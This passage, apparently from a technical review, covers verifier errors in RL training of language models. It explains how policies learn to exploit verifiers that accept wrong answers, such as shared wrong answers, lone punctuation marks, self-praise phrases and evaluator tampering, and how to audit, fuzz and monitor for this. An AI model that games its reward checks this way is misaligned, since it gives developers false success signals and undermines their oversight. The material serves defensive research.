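In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a word that the verifier accepted came to dominate the models' outputs, while accepted bugs stayed at 15%. *Wrong the Same Way* proposes that the difference depends on how many questions the verifier accepts the same mistake on. A policy uses one set of weights, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. Accepting a wrong answer on one question makes that answer more likely on other questions, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

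The experiment used a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model could answer with any two-digit string, which let the researchers calculate the exact probability of each answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The number of errors was always the same, and only the number of problems sharing a wrong answer changed.

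Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the figure ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. The gap was wider with GRPO on sampled answers, as in ordinary training. Training still suppressed the separate wrong answers, but when all the problems shared one, the wrong share of accepted responses rose by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, so that updates couldn't spread between problems, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

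The paper also derives an approximate test for whether a wrong answer will spread. It compares the policy's overall pass rate with the share of the wrong answer's total probability, summed across questions, that falls on questions where the verifier accepts it. (The full version also weights each question by how strongly its updates affect the others.) If the share is higher than the pass rate, training on the other questions makes the wrong answer more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. For example, suppose the policy passes 50% of the time and gives the answer 37 equally often on ten problems. If the verifier accepts 37 on eight of them, the share is 80% and the answer spreads. If it accepts 37 on three, the share is 30% and the answer becomes less common. Because the pass rate rises during training, a mistake may spread at first and become less common later.

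This affects which errors to fix. The researchers started from a verifier with both a shared mistake and scattered ones, and compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the shared mistake gave a final accuracy of 98.7%, and removing the scattered ones gave 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training curve would not have shown which repair was better.

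The two studies agree fairly well. A weak test for one programming task accepts bugs particular to that task, and the same bug gets no reward on other tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* would predict that such mistakes don't spread, and in the leaky-tests experiment they didn't. But they didn't shrink much either, whereas training strongly suppressed mistakes of this kind in the tiny model. *Wrong the Same Way* offers the comparison as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the necessary quantities on a real language model.

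If the hypothesis is right, the reassuring result about leaky tests will not hold for a test suite with a common flaw, such as a runner that passes any program that exits early. The leaky-tests experiment is still a reason not to assume that every false positive behaves like a planted trigger. In the tiny model, a shared mistake is always the same string, but programs can make the same mistake without sharing any code, for instance by never handling empty input. Neither study shows whether that kind of mistake spreads during training.

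The effect of sharing also depends on the training settings. At the two largest learning rates, the tiny model amplified even mistakes that the verifier accepted on only one problem.

### Four questions to ask about an error

A developer who has found an error can predict its likely effect by asking four questions.

1. Does the verifier reject right answers or accept wrong ones? If it rejects right answers, expect a delay, unless the policy has no acceptable way to give the right answer. A question with a wrong reference answer has both problems at once, and should be corrected or dropped.
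2. Can the policy produce whatever triggers the error? If it can, the developer should also count how many questions accept the same behaviour, and fix an error that works everywhere before one that works on a single task.
3. How often does the policy produce it now? A common trigger will affect training from the first steps. A rare one may fade, but a low count is weak reassurance if the run is long or the policy fails most questions.
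4. Does the behaviour help or hurt the task? The developer can grade a sample of answers with a more accurate check and calculate the trigger's conditional advantage. A positive value points to a plateau and a negative one to a possible collapse.

The table applies these questions to errors described earlier. The last column gives predictions, not measurements.

| Error | Where it works | Effect on the task | Likely result |
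|---|---|---|---|
| A string comparison rejects "0.25" when the reference is "1/4" | Questions with fractional answers | None, since the policy can write the fraction | Delay |
| A test for leap years checks only 2024 | One task | Harmful | Little growth |
| A tolerance accepts answers off by one above 10,000 | Questions with large answers | Slightly harmful | Plateau on those questions |
| A judge accepts a lone punctuation mark | Every question | Very harmful | Collapse, if the policy finds it |

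The case in the last row happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier. Their policy took about 450 iterations to find the flaw, longer than any of the three-word-phrase runs lasted. A developer should fix a harmful error that works on every question, even if no sampled answer has triggered it yet.

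## Auditing a verifier before training

A developer can find many of a verifier's errors before spending compute on a full training run. An audit compares the verifier's verdicts with more trustworthy ones on the same answers. It has six steps:

1. Sample outputs from the policy that will be trained, using the training questions and prompt.
2. Label each output right or wrong with a trusted check, such as an expert reader or a much larger test suite.
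3. Run the verifier on the same outputs and calculate both error rates.
4. Look for patterns in the errors.
5. Probe the verifier with constructed cases that the sample doesn't contain.
6. Train for a short trial while the trusted check scores the same rollouts without affecting the reward.

### Estimating both error rates

Suppose the trusted check finds that 200 of 500 sampled outputs are right and 300 are wrong.

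| Outputs | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 right | 180 | 20 | 10% false negatives |
| 300 wrong | 15 | 285 | 5% false positives |

Youden's index J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. For a rate p measured on n outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is 2.5 percentage points for the false-positive rate and 4.2 for the false-negative rate, so J could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.90.

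These margins assume that the outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's failures on eight rollouts of the same question had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 500 outputs drawn eight per question carry about as much information as 500 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 106, independent ones. Taking one output from each of 500 questions is better.

The 15 false positives make up 7.7% of the 195 accepted outputs, and that share would be higher on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

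Averages can also hide a pattern. Suppose 12 of the 15 false positives end with the same phrase, and only 20 of the 300 wrong outputs contain it. The verifier then accepts 60% of wrong outputs with the phrase and about 1% of the rest. A policy could learn to write that phrase every time, so the 60% matters more than the overall rate of 5%. The developer should break down the errors by answer format, length, subject and difficulty before trusting J.

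### Why zero errors is not enough

If the verifier had accepted none of the 300 wrong outputs, its false-positive rate could still be close to 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n cases puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3/n.

If a verifier accepts about 1% of wrong outputs, training can still reinforce many of them. Each step of DeepSeek's run had 512 rollouts. If half were wrong and the verifier accepted 1% of those, it would give two or three undeserved rewards per step. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would require testing the verifier on about 3,000 wrong outputs and finding that it rejects them all. A verifier at that limit could still give about 2,700 undeserved rewards over the whole run.

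Those rewards would do little harm if they were scattered at random. But if they all go to a single behaviour, the policy can learn to repeat it. On a question where the other 15 rollouts fail, the accepted one gets an advantage of +3.87. The policy may hardly ever produce such a behaviour before training, so larger samples are an inefficient way to look for it. Constructed cases can test for it directly.

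### Labels the audit can rely on

The verifier and the trusted check disagree on only 35 outputs in the example, so an expert can reread all of them. Some of the disagreements may come from labelling mistakes. The expert should also read a sample of the outputs where the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

Using a panel of language models instead of people is tempting, but the panel may share its mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

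effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges count as 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%.

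Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. Judges might share fewer errors on mathematics problems with one right answer. But the panel was also equivalent to about two independent votes on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with known preferences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes there, and that adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. Adding different kinds of judges therefore helps more than adding similar ones.

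Panels of judges can still reduce human work. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on individual rubric criteria. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time, but when they didn't, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time. People should label the disputed cases and spot-check the unanimous ones.

### Rewriting right answers

Rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form gives a test case that needs no labelling, because any rejection is a false negative. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Some of the rewrites changed the answer's meaning to test for false positives.

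Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The table's last column adds the remaining forms, using the paper's counts.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted, claimed forms | Equivalent rewrites accepted, all forms |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87% |
| String, numerical and symbolic checks in sequence | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
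| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The string normalizer loses its lead in the last column because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. These rejections matter if the policy writes such answers and, for fractions, if the developer wants to accept 2/4 for 1/2.

The two checkers at 87% fail for different reasons. The one that runs three checks in sequence gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, because it crashed, timed out or failed to parse them, and it accepted all the rest. An audit should count missing verdicts separately, because fixing them takes a better parser, not a looser comparison.

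Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, it rejected ½ when a full stop was added after it. Such failures are easy to fix, but the 93% partly reflects the choice of test cases, since half of the equivalent rewrites were of this type. The configuration rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%) as whitespace and punctuation rewrites (37.2%). Xin, who did not train any models, notes that real outputs contain these forms in different proportions, so a developer should weight each kind of rewrite by how often the policy produces it.

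The rewrites that changed the meaning exposed the off-by-one error described earlier. The checker with three checks accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but this average doesn't show that the error depends entirely on the size of the reference answer.

The corresponding test for a process reward model (PRM) is to edit solutions the way Tiwari and colleagues did and check whether the scores change only when the mathematics changes.

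### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs. Ray gave each generated response to two versions of a verifier, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. A response that the buggy version accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate exploit, and a person can then decide which version is right.

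The buggy versions accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't measure how common such bugs are in practice.

| Repairs to the arithmetic checker, in order | Wrong answers accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None; accepts the first number in the response | 100 |
| Require a marked final answer | 28 |
| Reject contradictory final answers | 28 |
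| Tighten the numerical tolerance | 0 |

The second repair made no difference on these cases. For programs, ignoring printed output reduced the number of wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

Ray also fuzzed existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. Each of the 10 had the right value somewhere in the prose but no properly marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 right ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A validator for structured data accepted none of its 80 wrong cases because it couldn't parse any of them, so that result doesn't show whether it can distinguish a good tool call from a bad one.

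Ray's random search over a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit within four attempts in every trial on arithmetic and tool calls. Ray did not train a language model, however, and a real policy chooses from far more responses. Fuzzing also finds only the kinds of error that its rewriting rules can generate, so a clean result rules out only those bugs.

### Public tests of verifiers

Benchmarks help a developer choose which verifiers to audit. Two unrelated works are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tests verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. Its main set has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong response. A harder set has 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. At least two people labelled each response, and another annotator settled disagreements.

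| Verifier | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row is calculated from the share of wrong responses in each set. GPT-4o's 72.6% accuracy on the hard set is barely better than rejecting every response. Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined that set, so it is at a disadvantage there. Its accuracy on the main set fell to 78.9% when Yan and colleagues removed the reference answers.

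The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall. Since about 45% of the responses are right, readers can use those two figures to estimate a rough false-positive rate.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, implied |
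|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained for checking | 90.0% | 85.5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 83.5% | 93.7% | 25% |

The general model accepts more right answers but also about four times as many wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error if the policy can learn to cause it. Both verifiers had to answer within eight tokens. When Li and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted fell to 75.9%. In biology, it fell from 83% to 29%. An audit should therefore use the same prompt, software version and output limit as training.

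*RubricEval* tests whether a judge can tell if a response meets a single criterion. It has 3,486 judgments, split into an easy and a hard set. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where its J was about 0.12. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%.

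The top score needs some caution, because the hard set contains only cases where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on the label after reviewing other judges' arguments, which probably favours o3. People agreed with 85% of the 160 labels they checked from both sets, so small differences between the best judges mean little.

### Whether the audit predicts training

Some evidence suggests that verifiers with better scores on fixed tests produce better policies. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with five different verifiers, and those that scored well on the team's benchmark produced larger gains. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, reports that a verifier's accuracy explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the trained policies' scores. A 14-billion-parameter policy that started at 24.8% reached 47.1% with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and 42.2% with Qwen3-4B.

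These correlations cover verifiers of widely different quality, so they are less useful for choosing between two good ones. For example, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier improved on the fixed test but then caused a collapse.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It measured flawed verifiers with an exact check and trained a policy against each. The task uses lists of access rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter and score the explanation from 0 to 1.

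They built seven kinds of degraded verifier and tested them on constructed explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. They measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

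| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if the named ones settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards naming the relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
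| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little or no harm, and those above it left the policy worse than before training. The judge is a good test of the method because it overrated the policy's explanations at the start of training, which led Arunkumar and colleagues to informally expect hacking. But the audit had found that the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policy improved about as much as it did with the exact verifier. This result comes from a single run, and the judge's audit used the training rules, while the other figures come from a separate set of test cases.

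Selection error alone doesn't explain the first degraded verifier, which had the highest error but not the worst result. Its reward soon reached the maximum for every rollout, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied selection error s by the share u of steps on which rewards differed, which a short pilot run can measure:

loss of true score ≈ β × s × u

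In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. An overrating verifier with s = 0.2 and u = 0.5 would cause a drop of about 0.18.

The formula fitted those runs well, but the researchers derived it after the training. When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, the values of β fell to 0.565 and 0.175, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The order stayed the same, with overrating verifiers again doing more harm for the same s × u. The audit can therefore help rank verifiers, but it can't predict how many points a bad one will take away.

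Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend choosing a verifier that underrates explanations over one that overrates them. The table supports this only weakly. The verifier with 30% misreadings underrated explanations but did as much damage as the worst overrating one, because it gave a misleading signal at every step.

### Errors that appear as the policy improves

An audit uses outputs the policy produces before training, and its later outputs may be harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of the right solutions from both, its J would be 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.12 on Qwen3-32B's.

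Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently to the wrong answer, which leaves fewer signs of error for a judge to notice. Judges rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, often because they had solved the problem wrongly themselves. Difficulty had less effect on how often they accepted wrong solutions.

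This experiment compared different models, so it doesn't show how quickly one policy's mistakes become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi say that audits on fixed outputs may understate exploitable errors, and that no one had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Wang's training runs come close to such a measurement, since judges accepted far more wrong answers late in training than at the start. The policies were producing more of the wrong answers that the judge tended to accept, and were not getting better at mathematics.

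A developer can prepare for the first problem by adding wrong answers from a stronger model to the audit. The second problem appears only when a policy trains against the verifier, so the audit also needs a trial training run.

### Running the trial

During the trial, the verifier supplies the reward, and the trusted check scores the same rollouts, or a random sample of them if the check is slow. *VeriCUA* (2026) did this for agents that operate graphical interfaces, comparing a judge's verdicts with the results of a program that tested whether each task had succeeded. The judge agreed with the program 77.8% of the time with only a prompt and 81.4% after training. The reward curve can't replace this comparison because, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, information from training alone is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

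At each checkpoint, the developer should track the false-positive rate and the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a poor substitute for the false-positive rate, since it can fall just because the policy gets more questions right.

A short trial can miss problems that appear later in training. A 100-step trial would have revealed the problem with Egashira and colleagues' 10% tolerance, but not the exploit that Huang and colleagues' policy learned after about 450 iterations.

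After the trial, the developer should repeat the audit on outputs from the last checkpoint. If the verifier in the worked example now accepts 30 of 300 wrong outputs instead of 15, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and someone should read those 30 before the full run begins.

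## Detecting and correcting exploitation during training

An audit before training can't rule out errors that the policy has yet to find, so a developer also has to watch the run itself. Every run produces rollouts, verdicts and a reward curve, but these aren't enough. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin derive the condition under which accepted errors multiply, then prove that no monitor can reliably detect them from the training record alone.

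### When accepted errors multiply

Moya and colleagues sort responses into right answers (G), wrong answers that the verifier accepts (H) and answers that it rejects (N). Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its total probability, which is the change in the policy's weights that makes the group more likely fastest. If training follows the gradient of the verifier reward, q grows exactly when

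(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, the leakage from correctness to hacking, is positive if the change in weights that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so their contribution grows as they become more common.

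Suppose a question has only three possible answers, one of each type, and the model has a separate adjustable weight for each. The leakage is then −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2, so the condition becomes 2q > 1. An error that makes up 60% of accepted answers therefore becomes more likely relative to the right answer, but one that makes up 30% becomes less likely. A language model uses the same weights for all answers, so the leakage can be positive if right answers sound more confident than rejected ones and accepted errors sound more confident still. Errors then spread even when they are rare.

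A policy can improve even as q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are both right and accepted. If it later accepts 80% and 20% of those are wrong, that share rises to 64%. If it then accepts 90% and 40% of those are wrong, the share falls to 54%. Only the second change is reward hacking in the sense of reward rising while correctness falls.

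Moya and colleagues saw all of these patterns in simulations with a simple policy. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness kept improving. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout, although the verifier reward rose in all three cases.

### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose a checker accepts any output that lists the input numbers in ascending order, and the policy learns to drop duplicates. Every accepted answer is correct if the specification allows this, but many are wrong if it doesn't. Training uses the checker's verdicts and not the specification, so two runs with the same starting weights and random choices would produce identical training records even if their specifications differed. A monitor that reads only the training record must flag both runs or neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

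Even with a complete training record, including every weight and gradient, a monitor can't identify which accepted answers are wrong, even if it is told that some are. Automatic remedies have the same limitation. A rule that suppresses duplicate-free lists removes errors under one specification but correct answers under the other. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is also limited in this way because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

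The analysis assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer, a fixed set of prompts, and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. Real training breaks all of these assumptions, which limits how precisely the growth condition applies. The impossibility result is more robust because, as Moya and colleagues point out, a verifier that also rejects some right answers only gives a monitor more possibilities to tell apart.

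The theorem's most important assumption in practice is that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the verdicts. A person reading the rollouts usually knows more, for example that a sorted list should keep its duplicates. Monitors that read responses with this kind of knowledge can therefore work, but the theorem implies that no statistic computed from rewards and gradients alone can guarantee that a run is sound.

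### How audits break the deadlock

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses an audit to check whether answers the verifier accepted are actually right. Moya and colleagues use the audit labels to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors more common. They remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then subtract the rest from the ordinary update. To a first approximation, this correction doesn't alter how fast acceptance grows, so any reduction in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in accepted right answers.

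They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits according to a table, producing twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, averaged over five runs, the results on new problems were:

| Training | Right answers | Accepted answers | Accepted errors |
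|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |

The runs in the last row averaged only 72 audits each. Without the projection step, which protects the acceptance rate, final accuracy was slightly higher (98.4% with full auditing), but improvement was slower in the early rounds.

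The task made correction easier. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the model both the right method and the exploit, so the correction only had to shift it from one to the other. The audits were also error-free, and because accepted answers were chosen at random, any accepted error could be caught. The comparison omits the simplest use of the same labels, which is to set the reward of each audited error to zero. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, an accepted error would earn an average reward of 0.75 and a right answer would earn 1, so training should still favour right answers, but more slowly.

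### Checking a sample at fixed intervals

Most developers can get much of the benefit without changing the training algorithm. At fixed intervals, they can run the trusted check from the trial on a sample of rollouts, again without using its results in the reward. The sample should contain mostly accepted answers, because that is where the exploits are, and some rejected ones.

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers, and the trusted check finds that 15 of 150 accepted answers are wrong and 5 of 50 rejected answers are right. The estimated oracle reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, with a margin of about 4 percentage points. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted make up an estimated 8% of all answers, and wrong answers that it rejected make up another 18%, so the estimated false-positive rate is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%. With margins this wide, the trend over several checks is more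 informative than any one result.

If the trusted check uses 20 times as much compute per answer as the verifier, checking 200 answers every 20 steps would add about 39% to the verification compute of a run with 512 rollouts per step. A developer who also uses audits to correct the updates needs a separate sample for monitoring, since a policy can also learn to exploit errors the auditor misses.

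*Rubric Dropout* shows how the curves for the two rewards diverge. Researchers at Scale AI and several universities trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a different medical benchmark.

In the medical run, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points between its peak, near step 200, and step 600. These declines did not show in the reward on the training questions, which averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run over the last 200 steps.

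Changes in the gap between the two judges' scores matter more than its size. A judge that is always 20 points too generous raises all of its own scores by the same amount, but that can't make the other judge's scores start to fall. The researchers acknowledge that a trusted judge may also make different mistakes as the policy changes, so people should read some of the answers that both judges accept.

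In other runs, the rewards diverge differently. In a plateau, the oracle reward merely stays flat. Gupta and Joshi also describe a rebound, in which an exploit fails, becomes less common, and later succeeds, as happened with the small model that learned to tamper with its evaluator. One reassuring check after a suspected exploit is therefore not enough reason to relax monitoring.

### How long policies take to find a bias

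How often to check for exploits depends on how fast they spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this speed by planting biases in a judge (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical tasks (HealthBench). The reward was an ordinary judge's score, which stood in for true quality, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

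They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two rewards and the feature appeared in a substantial share of top-scoring answers. Any threshold is arbitrary, so they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result. The table also gives an estimate from an auditing agent that did not know the answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began at step | Range over thresholds | Agent's estimate |
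|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Two other runs showed no exploitation, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in those tasks. Among the HealthBench runs, the self-praise run hurt performance the most. The trained model scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

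Within each task, policies found a feature sooner if it had accompanied successful answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. The two self-praise features had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and the two that policies found earliest in each task had ratios just above 1. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with sound reasoning, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

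Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked to. A developer who checks every 100 steps could therefore miss most of an exploit's growth. Checking every 20 or 25 steps leaves time to act, and the checks are still needed after 400 clean steps.

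### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not to the separate bonus or the ordinary judge's score. It could search the logs and write programs to analyse them. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, counted how often the suspected feature appeared, and narrowed down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply.

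The better of its two versions was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format case. General coding agents given the same files also found the hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them over time, missed half of the hacked runs. Giving it the scores too didn't help. A single answer that ends with self-praise may look harmless, and the pattern is visible only when nearly every late answer ends that way.

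This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, since the agent uses knowledge about what a good answer contains. It would probably have a harder time with accepted errors that look like right answers, such as a wrong sum in a tidy solution. All six runs given to the agent were hacked, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. The agent also worked backwards from complete logs, comparing late answers with early ones, which it couldn't do during a live run until the exploit had begun to spread.

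### Matching the correction to the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that researchers have tested most corrections against only one kind of error. The methods they cover include two corrections for known error rates, by Cai and colleagues (2025) and El Mansouri and colleagues (2026). The table lists these with other corrections.

| Correction | Error in the test |
|---|---|
| Adjustment for known error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues | Independent random flips |
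| Adjustment for known error rates, Cai and colleagues | Errors that depend on whether the answer is right and on its format |
| Audit correction, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | One planted exploit that works on every question |
| Judge retrained on failures, Zhao and colleagues | Empty answers, on a fixed test |
| *Rubric Dropout* | A weak judge's over-generous marks |
| Critic trained alongside the policy, RLAC | False claims and faulty code |
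| A correct check on some steps, Egashira and colleagues | Planted keywords and tolerances |
| Step scores only when every answer fails, *VeriGate* | A PRM's misleading scores |
| A second look at rejected answers, *TinyV* | Right answers that rules reject |
| Penalties for monitored actions, the Qwen team | Looked-up solutions and other known shortcuts |

**Known error rates.** If a verifier accepts a share b of wrong answers and has Youden's index J, the adjusted reward is

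adjusted reward = (reward − b) / J

With b = 0.1 and J = 0.7, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers, which this verifier accepts 80% of the time, average 1, and wrong answers average 0. But GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so applying the same adjustment to every rollout leaves the advantages unchanged. A correction has to act on the advantages directly or use different rates for different kinds of answer.

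Uncorrected verifier errors can substantially reduce a model's performance. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected runs. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, since restoring a standard clip on the updates recovered about 6 points in a short test. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

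Known error rates are little help against an exploit. Once the policy has learned a trigger that the verifier always accepts, the false-positive rate for answers containing it is 100%, but the formula still uses 10%, so a wrong answer with the trigger gets the same reward of 1.29 as an accepted right answer. Zhu and Kang found that such adjustments don't reliably help with wrong reference answers either.

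A developer who finds an exploit can retrain the judge on examples of it labelled as incorrect, as Zhao and colleagues did with empty answers. The new data should also include correct answers with the same surface feature. Otherwise the judge may learn to reject any answer with that feature, replacing false positives with false negatives.

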